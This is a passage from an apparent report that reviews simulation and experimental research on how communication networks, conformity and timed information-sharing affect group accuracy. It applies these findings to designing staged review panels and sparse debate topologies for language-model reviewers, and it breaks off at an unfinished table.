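The rounds continue until every agent has gone back to the old method or every agent is almost certain that the new one is better. Agents never use a method they think is worse just to learn more about it. Zollman defends this assumption in part by arguing that scientists earn rewards for current successes and that each would rather leave risky exploration to someone else.

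Zollman compared three kinds of network. In a ring, each agent sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one more agent in the middle, who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, every agent sees everyone's results. With ten agents, a ring has 10 links, a wheel has 18 and a complete network has 45.

### One unlucky round

An example with three agents shows how extra links can do harm. The agents consider two possibilities, that the new method succeeds 60% of the time or that it succeeds 40% of the time. Their credences in 60% are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Because these are all above 0.5, each agent tries the method ten times. The true rate is 60%, but the first agent is unlucky and gets only 3 successes. The other two get 5 each.

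A success is 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as it is if the rate is 40%, and the reverse holds for a failure. Bayes' rule therefore takes a simple form when we write credences as odds, meaning the credence divided by one minus the credence:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

Five successes and five failures leave an agent's odds unchanged. Three successes and seven failures multiply them by 1.5^(−4), or about 0.2. This lowers the odds of an agent with a credence of 0.55 from 1.22 to 0.24, and its credence to 0.19.

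The last two columns show the credences after this round in a complete network and in a line, where the first and third agents each exchange results only with the second.

| | Successes in 10 | Credence before | After, complete network | After, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 3 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Second agent | 5 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Third agent | 5 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the complete network, all three agents go back to the old method. Its results provide no evidence about the new one, so their credences never change again and the group stays wrong.

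In the line, the third agent does not see the bad run and keeps testing. If it gets 6 successes in each of the next two rounds, the second agent's credence returns to 0.60 and that agent starts testing again. Two rounds with the same result by the second agent then bring the first agent's credence back to 0.55.

The third agent might not have saved the group, since it could have had a bad run too. Before any results come in, the chance that all three give up after the first round is about 4.8% in the complete network and 2.4% in the line.

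Sparse networks protect a group against wrongly rejecting the new method. That mistake is permanent because the group gets no further evidence about the method once it stops using it. If the group wrongly favours the new method instead, it keeps using it and will eventually discover the mistake from its own results.

### Reliability and speed

Zollman's 2007 simulations used a much harder problem, in which the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each agent made 1,000 attempts per round. Zollman tested the three kinds of network with three to ten agents, and also every possible network of six agents. Groups with more links settled on an answer faster but were more often wrong. In a replication with the same success rates, groups of ten agents reached the truth 89% of the time in the complete network and 97% in the ring.

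In a second paper, from 2010, Zollman removed the assumption that the agents know one method's success rate, so they had to estimate both. An agent might think method A succeeds 25% of the time and method B 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. It will use B, find that B performs as expected, and never discover that A is better. After 10,000 rounds, the ring was still the most reliable of the three networks and the complete network the least. Across all networks of up to six agents, those with more links did worse on average.

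Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Scientists suggested in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and a rival theory that excess acid caused them appeared at about the same time. Both theories had supporters until 1954, when Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but could not get his results published and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. The two won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

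Palmer had used a stain that does not show these bacteria well. Zollman sees no misconduct in this and thinks the scientists who believed the study behaved reasonably. The problem was that almost everyone read the study and found it convincing at the same time.

The case fits the model in one respect, because researchers who had dropped the bacterial theory stopped producing evidence about it. But Palmer's mistake came from his stain rather than a run of bad luck. More data always help in the model, whereas another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have missed the bacteria too. The field needed someone to use a different stain, as Warren did.

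### Few links or stubborn agents, but not both

Agents that are slow to change their minds can also keep a group from giving up on a method too soon. The 2010 model can represent this stubbornness because each agent's belief about a method works like a record of past successes and failures. An agent that starts with 4 imaginary successes and 4 imaginary failures expects a success rate of 50%. If it then sees 8 successes in 12 attempts, its estimate rises to 12/20, or 60%. After the same results, an agent that starts with 40 of each raises its estimate only to 48/92, or 52%.

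In the first simulations, Zollman drew these starting numbers at random between 0 and 4, so a single round of 1,000 attempts far outweighed them. Raising the maximum to 1,000 made little difference. With a maximum of about 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable. Above that, their order reversed, and the complete network was by far the most reliable.

| | Ring | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
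| Open-minded agents | Most reliable | Least reliable, because it settles too early |
| Very stubborn agents | Least reliable, because it often fails to agree | Most reliable |

Having either few links or stubborn agents helps a group because it keeps both methods in use for longer. Having both keeps the agents divided for too long, because stubborn agents need a lot of evidence to change their minds and agents in a ring receive little. Zollman concludes that a group needs transient diversity, a variety of views that lasts long enough for the group to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement.

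The failures in the bottom left of the table differ from those in the top right. The open-minded complete networks agreed on the wrong method, while many of the stubborn rings still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts this lack of agreement as failure because 10,000 rounds of experiments is already an extreme amount of work.

### Only when the problem is hard

Zollman believed that the ring would beat the complete network no matter how much the two methods differed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this by rerunning the model at least 10,000 times for each combination of the better method's success rate (50.1% to 70%), the number of attempts per round (1 to 6,000) and the group size (4 to 100 agents).

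With ten agents and 1,000 attempts each, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% and above. To show why, the table gives the calculated chance that the better method succeeds in fewer than half of the attempts in a single round, and so looks worse than the old one.

| True success rate of the better method | One agent, 1,000 attempts | Ten agents, 10,000 attempts |
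|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 42% |
| 51% | 25% | 2% |
| 52.5% | 5% | Less than one in a million |

At 50.1%, pooling all ten agents' results hardly makes them less likely to be misleading, so a complete network can easily lead every agent to the wrong conclusion. At 52.5%, one agent can still have a bad round, but in a complete network it also sees its colleagues' results, which will outweigh its own.

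Smaller batches of data increased the ring's advantage. Agents who reconsider after every ten attempts have more chances to quit during a short losing streak than agents who wait for 1,000 attempts.

The advantage of fewer connections shrank in larger groups, which collected so much evidence that they were rarely wrong. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

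In these simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, the ring never did worse than the complete network, so its only clear drawback was that it was slower. They still doubt that communities should cut their links. Sparse networks help when good data are scarce, so hiding some of the data is an odd response. They would prefer agents who keep exploring, or a rule that requires more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Either would keep a group from settling too early while letting everyone see all the results.

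They also question how much the model can tell us about real science. A less connected community could reach the truth more often, but this happens in only a small range of the model's settings, and nobody knows which real communities, if any, resemble those settings. Two experiments with people had found some evidence of a similar effect.

The benefit of transient diversity held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found it in all the models they discussed, but it may not be universal. In a later model with a different structure, diversity was linked to success only under specific conditions, and it was sometimes not the main reason a group did well.

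Using fewer links is only one way to get this diversity. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares it with four others, including larger groups and stronger starting beliefs, and finds that greater accuracy often required a lot of resources.

### Agents who explore, mislead or repeat themselves

The ring's advantage also depends on how often the agents experiment. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, eight agents usually choose the method with the better record but sometimes try the other one. Rings did better when agents experimented 5% of the time, and complete networks did better at 35%. At the higher rate, somebody is nearly always testing each method, so the group no longer needs poor communication to keep both in use. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank as the better method's advantage became easier to see.

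More connected groups can do better when some investigators have no interest in the truth, which is a serious exception. Holman and Bruner (2015) found this in a model that included agents who only try to win the others over to their own view. A community that expects biased research, for example from companies with a product to sell, should therefore want more links between its members.

Links can do harm even when no one abandons a method. In Angere and Olsson's (2016) model, agents pass on opinions instead of experimental results, and agents in a dense network flood each other with messages that repeat what others have already said. More links could help if the agents shared only information they were highly certain of and did not recycle it. Hu and Qu found a similar problem in language models, which treated a repeated assertion as new evidence.

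Instead of having fewer links, agents might see all of their colleagues' results but give them less weight. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that discounting good evidence delays agreement on the truth. Selective discounting is worse. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) changes Zollman's model so that agents are uncertain about evidence from others and trust it less when it comes from someone whose beliefs differ from their own. A group can then split permanently into two camps that no longer learn from each other, even though they are still linked.

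In other models, investigators search for the highest point on a landscape instead of choosing between two methods. Weisberg and Muldoon placed their followers and mavericks on such a landscape. Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Question Difficulty, Epistemic Success, and Convergence* that the network's effect on accuracy and speed in this kind of search also depends on the question the group is trying to answer.

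### Wanting to agree

Zollman's agents care only about which method works. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a wish to do the same as one's neighbours. If *a* neighbours used method A in the last round and *b* neighbours used method B, an agent values A at:

k(a − b) + expected success rate of A

The value of B is calculated the same way, with *a* and *b* swapped. The number *k* measures how much the agent cares about fitting in.

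In random networks of ten agents, the better method succeeded 55% of the time and the other 50%. The whole group ended up using the better method in 96% of runs when *k* was 0.0005, but in only 55% of runs when *k* was 0.1.

The formula explains the size of the drop. In a complete network of ten, an agent whose nine colleagues all use A gives A a bonus of 2 × 9 × *k* over B. If *k* is 0.0005, the bonus is 0.009, and a real difference of 0.05 in success rates can overcome it. If *k* is 0.1, the bonus is 1.8, and no evidence could persuade this agent to switch because success rates can differ by at most 1.

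Conformity also leads agents to act against their beliefs. With *k* at 1, all ten agents used the same method in 99% of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. In the rest, some agents thought the group had chosen wrongly but never acted on that belief. Someone who looked only at the group's behaviour would miss this disagreement.

Conformity does more harm when groups have more methods to choose from. With *k* at 0.5, groups found the best of three methods 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, both about the same as picking at random. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

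The ring did best again when conformity was strong, but for a different reason. Where a stretch of agents using A meets a stretch using B, the agent at the border has one neighbour using each method. Their pressures cancel out, so the agent decides on the evidence, and the better method can spread along the ring one agent at a time. In a complete network, by contrast, every agent faces nearly the same majority.

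A group with few links can still fail to agree on the better method, depending on how those links are arranged. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried two tightly connected groups joined by a single link. When conformity was strong enough, the two groups settled on different methods in 25% to 50% of runs. The agent linked to the group with the better method could see that it was better, but kept using its own group's method and so never produced the results that might have convinced its colleagues.

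### Evidence that arrives anyway

Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), an overview of the field, concludes that the number of links in a group has no simple relationship to the accuracy of its beliefs. The relationship depends largely on where the evidence comes from.

When people only have to combine opinions they already hold, the main danger is that the group gives too much weight to the opinions of members who have far more links than others. If everyone is equally reliable, the best networks give all members the same number of links. The ring and the complete network both do this, but a network in which everybody listens to one central person does not. The complete network is the fastest at spreading a piece of correct news.

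Sparse networks have a particular advantage when people must search for evidence and their beliefs determine where they look. Even then, Zollman accepts that diversity matters little if the problem is easy, since most people would solve it alone. Keeping a group diverse also slows agreement and can leave the group polarised.

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) presents a more recent model, which shows the effect of links between agents when the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's choices. It simulates the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. One theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a burnt object should get lighter. The other held that burning takes up oxygen, so the object should get heavier. Each "pluralist" agent keeps a separate set of predictions for each theory and a running score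 of how well each theory has done. A "monist" agent has only a single set of estimates.

In the main experiment, 24 agents in a complete network first saw objects lose mass, then saw them gain it. After the change, four agents continued to see everything clearly, while the other twenty received only faint evidence of it. Hallgren and colleagues varied what the agents could tell each other:

- When agents shared how strongly they favoured each theory, the twenty poorly informed agents came round to oxygen.
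- When they shared only what each theory predicted, the twenty did not come round within the 600 rounds of the simulation. They moved towards oxygen even more slowly than agents who shared nothing.
- When they shared both, the twenty came round sooner than with the first kind of message alone, and their predictions were more accurate.

Hearing which theory others favour therefore helped here, whereas in an information cascade it misleads people. One difference is that these agents passed on a graded score reflecting all the evidence so far, not just a vote. Another is that the four well-informed agents were right. The experiment did not test what would happen if they had been misled, as the readers of Palmer's study were.

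In a further test, agents shared both kinds of message in four networks. The change of theory spread quickly through the complete network and through a wheel with a well-informed agent at the centre. It spread more slowly when the well-informed agents formed a separate cluster with a few links to the rest. In the ring, support for oxygen was still rising when the simulation ended.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of Zollman's, but the two results are compatible. Hallgren and colleagues gave their agents new observations every round, whichever theory they favoured, and kept both theories available. No group could stop receiving evidence by abandoning a theory too early, so a sparse network offered no protection against that mistake and only slowed the spread of information. They suggest letting the agents choose their own experiments next, which would test whether an agent that keeps a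 rejected theory in mind is also more likely to go back and test it.

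## How long should disagreement last?

Reviewers who agree after one exchange may never run the test that would have changed their verdict, but if they never agree, the developer has no verdict to act on. Some of Zollman's simulated groups failed by settling too early, and others by staying divided.

Disagreement also does harm while it lasts, because some members of the group keep using a worse method. Suppose a clinic's standard treatment works for 60% of patients, and its doctors give every tenth patient an alternative that works for 40%. They lose two recoveries per 100 patients. But if the alternative worked for 80%, the doctors would learn this from the same experiment, and switching would gain 20 recoveries per 100.

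Decision theorists have worked out good rules for one person in this position. A simple one is to choose the option with the best record most of the time and try others occasionally, but less often as evidence builds up. Wu and O’Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, ask how a scientific community could come close to following such a rule. They compare the ways of prolonging disagreement that have worked in simulations, and reject several as impractical or unethical.

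| Way of prolonging disagreement | Why it works in simulations | Judgement of Wu and O’Connor |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer connections | A misleading result reaches fewer people | Usually does more harm than good |
| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | People keep testing a theory after bad results | Too risky to encourage and hard to control |
| Distrust between groups | Each group relies more on its own results | Don't encourage distrust, but do recruit people from more varied backgrounds |
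| Ignoring a marginalised group | The dominant group sees less evidence, so it tries more options | Unjust, so promote the ignored group's work instead |
| Companies keeping their results secret | Everyone else sees less evidence and explores for longer | Require companies to share, perhaps after a delay |
| Funding for unpopular research | Somebody keeps testing the less promising option | Promising |

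The funding proposal comes closest to the decision theorists' rule. An agency could give most of its money to the leading theory and reserve a small share for its rivals. Where experts disagree about which projects are promising, the agency could reject the clearly weak ones and choose among the rest by lottery.

The main obstacle is that scientists choose their own topics, and a laboratory full of specialised equipment can't easily change direction. The developer of an AI panel doesn't have this problem, and can tell one reviewer to keep looking for evidence against the verdict the others favour. That reviewer has to look for evidence and not just object. The "devil's advocate" in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment just objected, and made little difference.

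Wu and O'Connor's advice against limiting communication has an exception that resembles a review panel. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams turn the same telescope data into a picture of a black hole. The teams used different methods and worked in isolation until they met to compare their pictures, which were similar. If they had talked earlier, one team's mistake could have spread to the others, and their agreement would have been weaker evidence that the picture was right. Isolation kept the teams' checks on the same question independent, whereas in Zollman's model it keeps an unpopular theory alive.

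### Copying a better solution instead of the best

Zollman's agents choose between two known methods. In other models, agents search among a huge number of possible solutions, and the result depends on how they copy each other.

The most common of these models is the NK landscape, which social scientists borrowed from biology. A solution is a string of *N* zeros and ones, each standing for one element of the solution, and *K* measures how much the value of each element depends on the others. Suppose that there are only two elements, and that the four possible solutions have these scores:

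| 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 90 |

An agent at 00 that changes one digit at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach 11, because either change on its own lowers the score. It can get there only by copying an agent that has already found it. If *K* is zero, there are no such traps, and every agent can reach the best solution alone.

Lazer and Friedman used this model in 2007. Each agent copied its best neighbour's solution if that was better than its own, and otherwise searched by changing single digits. Dense networks did best on simple problems because good solutions spread quickly. On complex problems, sparse networks took longer but found better solutions, because agents in dense networks soon all copied the same good solution and got stuck near it.

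Agents can avoid this without cutting any links if they stop copying the best solution. A later version of the simulation compared two communities of 100 agents that had the same network, problem and starting solutions. At regular intervals, agents in the first community copied the best solution among their neighbours, while agents in the second copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own. Between rounds of copying, agents in both communities searched by changing single digits.

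Averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting, the first community's score was ahead early on, but the second's was usually higher at the end. Adding links made the first community's final score much worse and hardly affected the second's.

Suppose, for example, that agents have found three solutions, which score 40, 50 and 60. A series of small changes could raise the 60 to 70, or the 50 to 90. If all the agents copy the best solution, they all move to the 60 and finish at 70. If they copy any solution better than their own, those with the 40 split between the 50 and the 60. The ones who chose the 50 may reach 90 before the next exchange, and everyone else can then copy them.

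When agents copied each other every round, the advantage was less reliable, because the group could settle on the first improvement before anyone had time to develop a better one.

Agents who care only about their own results have little reason to copy any better solution rather than the best one. In a community where 40% of agents copied any better solution and the rest copied the best, the final score fell between those of communities where every agent followed the same rule. The agents who copied the best did well early and still benefited from what the others discovered later. Scientists might therefore need some reward for exploring, but a developer can give every AI agent the same rule.

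### A general principle?

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that all these mechanisms work by making a temporary variety of solutions last longer. They claim that anything that does this will improve the solution the group finally agrees on, but the group will take longer to reach it. They find this pattern in six kinds of model, including Zollman's, Hong and Page's, and the NK landscape.

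Some of the mechanisms that prolong disagreement look like defects. In one NK simulation, agents made mistakes when they copied each other, and groups found better solutions as the error rate rose, up to 50%, the highest rate tested. In a 1991 model of a company, the company's beliefs ended up more accurate when employees adopted them more slowly.

Derex and Boyd found a similar effect in an experiment with people in 2016. Groups of six combined ingredients into a remedy for a virus, and each successful remedy became an ingredient for later ones. To reach the best remedies, a group had to develop separate lines of work and then combine them. None of the groups whose members saw all of each other's work did this, but more than half of the partially connected groups did.

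The principle is hard to refute as it stands. If a mechanism keeps a group divided forever, a defender of the principle can always reply that the diversity was not transient. A developer also can't use the principle to work out in advance how much diversity is enough. Smaldino and colleagues accept that the mechanisms' effects don't simply add together, and that a well-connected network may be best when something else already keeps the group diverse.

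They also list four assumptions that the models share:

- Members can directly compare the quality of solutions.
- The problem is too complex for one member to solve alone.
- Members agree on which solutions are better.
- Members have the same goals and share information willingly.

The first and third assumptions are a problem for review panels. Agents trying to make a program faster can time each version and copy a faster one. Reviewers who disagree about a patch can't look up which verdict has the higher score, since that is what they are trying to find out. But they can often compare evidence, such as a test input that makes the patch fail.

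### Why experiments on networks disagree

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) tested the idea on people and found the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman found. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched for good solutions to a complex problem and saw some of each other's results. The experiments used eight different networks, and groups did better in those that spread information quickly, even though the problem had many local peaks and should have favoured slow networks.

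People in the fast networks also explored more than people in the slow ones. These experiments are therefore evidence against using sparse networks to preserve diversity, but not against diversity itself.

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) offers an explanation for the conflict. The study simulated 100 agents on ten networks, including Mason and Watts's eight. In each of 200 rounds, an agent looked at the solutions of a few others and picked either the best or the most common one. If that solution scored higher than its own, the agent adopted it. Otherwise, the agent tried changing one digit of its own solution.

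On complex problems, slow networks did better when agents copied the best solution they saw, and fast networks did better when agents copied the most common one. Agents who copy the best solution can all settle on the same one quickly, and a slow network delays this. Agents who wait for a solution to become common copy less and explore more, so their main difficulty is spreading a good discovery, which a fast network makes easier.

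Lazer and Friedman's agents copied their best-performing neighbour. Mason and Watts's participants were much more likely to copy a solution when two or three neighbours had it than when only one did, so they may have been following something like the second rule. Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which strategies the participants used.

A later experiment fits this explanation. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports 16 competitions in which groups of people built statistical models. Participants adopted only solutions better than their own, which is closer to Lazer and Friedman's rule. The slow networks won all 16 competitions, on both the group's best solution and its average solution.

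In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation, copying the most common solution beat copying the best one on every network, and it worked best when agents looked at only three others. This doesn't mean that AI reviewers should follow the majority, because the simulated agents adopted a common solution only after checking that it scored higher than their own. The language models that gave in to wrong peers in Hu and Qu's experiments had no such check.

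### Contact at intervals

A group can also change how often its members communicate, rather than who talks to whom. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes on every attempt. In others they saw them on every third attempt, and in the rest they never did.

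| | Every round | Every third round | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which someone found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Attempts that came close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Close attempts that led to an improvement | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

(A close attempt had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right, at a time when nobody in the group had found the shortest route.)

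Groups with contact every third round found routes that were about as good on average as those of groups in constant contact, and both did better than groups with no contact. Occasional contact therefore combined the good average of constant contact with the frequent best solutions of people working alone. Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route slightly more often than isolated groups (48.3% versus 44.1%), but the difference could be chance.

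The last two rows suggest that the problem with constant contact was that people often got close to the shortest route but then stopped improving. With occasional contact, even the person in the lead improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' routes. The leader had no better route to copy, but a worse route could still contain a few correct legs that the leader's lacked.

In a second set of trials, the software saved each person's best route and let them reload it with one click. People then tried fewer new routes, and the differences almost vanished, with the three kinds of group finding the shortest route in 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1% of trials. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that stored solutions affect people much as constant contact does, by keeping them close to what they already have.

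Something similar may happen to an AI reviewer that can still see its first review. Qu and colleagues suspected that models resisted correction because their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. A developer could use a fresh run of the model for the second review and show it the disputed claim but not the earlier argument.

Other work supports exploring first and sharing later. *Copy or collaborate?* simulated groups that collaborated for some of their ten rounds and copied each other for the rest. If they collaborated for at least one round before copying, fully connected groups did better than groups arranged in a line, on both the best solution and the average. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, cites evidence from human groups that networks that gradually become denser can outperform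 any fixed network.

### A staged review

These results suggest that reviewers should begin separately, share their evidence later and stop discussing after a set point. A panel could do this in five steps:

1. Each reviewer examines the output alone and writes down its verdict, its confidence, its reasons and any tests it ran.
2. An orchestrator passes the findings and tests to the other reviewers, without saying who made them or how many reviewers voted each way.
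3. Each reviewer tries to confirm or refute the findings, by running code where possible, and gives a second verdict. Another round follows only if this one produced new evidence, and there is a fixed maximum.
4. The orchestrator records every finding that is still in dispute, together with the first verdicts.
5. A rule chosen in advance turns the results into a decision.

Suppose three reviewers examine a function that calculates the average of a list of numbers. Two accept it, and the third reports that it crashes when the list is empty. An immediate majority vote would approve the function. In the staged procedure, the other two receive the claim and run the function on an empty list. If it crashes, all three reviewers can see the error, and the discussion ends.

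Reviewers might disagree about whether a function should return zero for an empty list. If the specification doesn't mention empty lists, another round of argument can't settle the matter, so the disagreement should go to whoever wrote the specification.

The evidence for the steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Separate first verdicts | Tested on safety judgements and factual questions, where seeing wrong verdicts first misled many models |
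| Sharing findings without the vote count | Partly tested: models judge specific errors in proofs better than whole proofs, but hiding the count is an inference |
| A limited number of rounds | Tested on answering questions, with mixed results |
| Recording dissent | Inferred |
| A decision rule chosen in advance | Tested on proofs and on feedback about code |

The evidence for this order comes mainly from simulations and from experiments with people. Most of the people were searching for solutions whose scores they could see, so their results are only weak evidence about AI reviewers.

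Research on people gives two more reasons to write findings down and share them before opinions. In a 1985 experiment that Smaldino and colleagues describe, students choosing a candidate each knew some facts that the others didn't. They mostly discussed what everyone already knew, so the private facts didn't affect their choice. A written list from each reviewer would at least show the whole panel such facts. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found that people in tightly clustered networks of 16 gathered more varied information but produced less varied theories. Reviewers might therefore benefit from sharing test results early and their explanations later, though the experiment varied the network and not the timing.

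The right number of rounds is unclear. Extra rounds made votes less accurate in Choi and colleagues' debates but more accurate in one of Zhao and colleagues' groups. However, that group also lost some right answers that only a minority had held at first. A record of the first verdicts would have preserved those answers, but someone would still have had to recognise which were right.

A developer can also use such a record to choose the number of rounds. When an error is found in an output the panel approved, the developer can check whether any reviewer flagged it and then withdrew the flag. If reviewers drop fewer real errors this way than they notice only after seeing someone else's finding, discussion is helping the panel catch errors. The developer can make a similar comparison for sound outputs to see whether discussion removes more false alarms than it creates.

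## Does the network matter when the reviewers are language models?

A sparse network helps Zollman's agents because it makes the group less likely to abandon a method too early and stop collecting the data that could show that it works. Many AI reviewers collect no data and read the same output each round, so a sparse network may not help them in this way.

### Do reviewers gather new evidence?

Zollman's agents share the results of their experiments, which *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes as a very limited kind of argument. Reviewers who reread a patch, by contrast, exchange arguments but receive no new results.

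For these reviewers, the warnings about cascades, repeated claims and overly influential members still apply. But the ring's advantage in Zollman's simulations doesn't carry over, because the evidence about the patch stays available even if the whole panel drops a suspicion. (Rereading does produce a little new evidence, as Dong's repeated readings did.)

Reviewers that run tests or look up sources are closer to Zollman's agents. Suppose a program crashes in 5% of runs, and each of four reviewers has time to run it ten times. If all four do so before comparing notes, the chance that at least one sees a crash is 87%. If the first reviewer reports its result immediately, and the others skip the test after hearing of ten clean runs, the chance falls to 40%. In the other 60% of cases, the panel drops a correct suspicion and doesn't return to it.

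A sparse network can outperform a dense one only when a single test can mislead. If a function always crashes on an empty list, one run is enough to show the bug, and every extra link between reviewers helps spread the result. Sparse networks should therefore help mainly with intermittent bugs, statistical claims and other errors that one test can easily miss. Rosenstock and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the ring network's advantage disappeared on easy problems.

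Tests also take time, which gives each reviewer a reason to leave them to others. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a task with a similar incentive. In each round, an agent can take a known reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an unknown option, which is worth 24. The option has the same value for everyone, so one agent's attempt informs every agent who can see it. An agent with many links may therefore do better by waiting for someone else to try it. The developer of a panel can avoid this by assigning each test to a particular reviewer.

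In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 published designs for debates among language models. Only 6.0% let the models consult outside sources for new evidence. In 72.2% of the designs, every model saw every other model's messages, and 88.7% kept the same links between models throughout the debate. Few of the studies compared these choices with alternatives.

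### Debating with fewer peers

The simplest reason to cut links is to save computation. Eight models exchange 56 messages per round if each reads all the others, but only 16 if each reads two. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared such networks. According to Motger and colleagues' summary, debates with fewer links used much less computation and were at least as accurate as fully connected ones.

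Later researchers built systems that learn which links to keep. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, tested whether this is worth the added complexity. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered questions from five benchmarks, alone in the first round and after reading two peers' answers in each later round. The table shows the accuracy of the group's majority answer, averaged over the benchmarks. The number of rounds includes the first.

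| Whom each model reads | Rounds | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two neighbours (a ring) | 14 | 76.3% | 57,250 |
| One fixed neighbour and one random peer | 14 | 77.1% | 57,520 |
| Two random peers, redrawn every round | 14 | 76.9% | 57,380 |
| Two peers chosen by a learned rule | 14 | 76.3% | 57,590 |
| Two random peers, redrawn every round | 3 | 77.3% | 12,360 |

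The learned rule did no better than random choice. Most of the scores are consistent with tests of about 50 questions, where one answer changes the score by two percentage points, so the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

The 78% saving in cost came from stopping after the third round and had little to do with random peers, which cost as much as a ring over 14 rounds. A ring stopped after the third round would presumably have cost just as little, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

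The researchers repeated the main comparisons on three of the benchmarks with three more models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither the ring nor a system that chose links based on the models' disagreement was clearly more accurate than random peers for any model on any benchmark. Luna scored higher after three rounds than after 14 on all three benchmarks, for instance 58.7% against 54.7% on hard science questions. GPT-4.1 scored higher after the longer debate on school mathematics, with 96.0% after 14 rounds against 91.3% after three.

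Every model in that study read two peers, so the study can't show what a complete network would have added. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, included one. They used six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. These are averages over the three:

| | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
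|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 77.0% | 2,500 |
| Ring | 78.8% | 4,200 |
| Two random peers | 78.9% | 4,200 |
| Complete network | 80.8% | 14,500 |
| Two peers chosen for reliability and disagreement | 82.7% | 4,400 |

The complete network was two points more accurate than the ring but used more than three times as many tokens. Gou and Liu's system, in the last row, did better than both. When selecting which peers a model reads, it gives priority to those with a good record who currently disagree with that model. On school mathematics, the system's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.5% without the records and to 82.1% without the preference for disagreement. But the system also gives reliable models more weight in the final vote, so its choice of links may explain only part of the gain.

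### Giving the best model more influence

*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports that a group benefits when its most accurate members have the most influence. Das and Roy formed groups of four open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families and measured how accurate each model was on its own. The models then discussed each question for three rounds, with some having more influence than others. The table shows how many percentage points the discussion added to the group's accuracy.

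| Who has the most influence | School maths | Academic subjects | Hard science | Common misconceptions | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (equal influence) | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| The most accurate models | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| Models chosen regardless of accuracy | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| The least accurate models | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

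The groups in the first row combined different models with different instructions, such as to explore or criticise. This diversity added at most two points, far less than giving the right models more influence did.

A developer who ranks the models wrongly can lose as much as a correct ranking would gain. If the ranking is either right or exactly reversed, it must be right more than two thirds of the time for unequal influence to help on average with the questions about common misconceptions. On academic subjects, slightly more than half the time is enough.

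Das and Roy compare each group's accuracy after the discussion only with its own accuracy before it. The best groups may therefore have done no better than their most accurate member alone, in which case the other three models raised the cost without improving accuracy.

Influence also affects how models treat evidence. In another experiment, Das and Roy changed only the status of the agent presenting the evidence. The table shows how often models moved towards the conclusion the evidence supported.

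| Evidence | Low-status source | High-status source |
|---|---|---|
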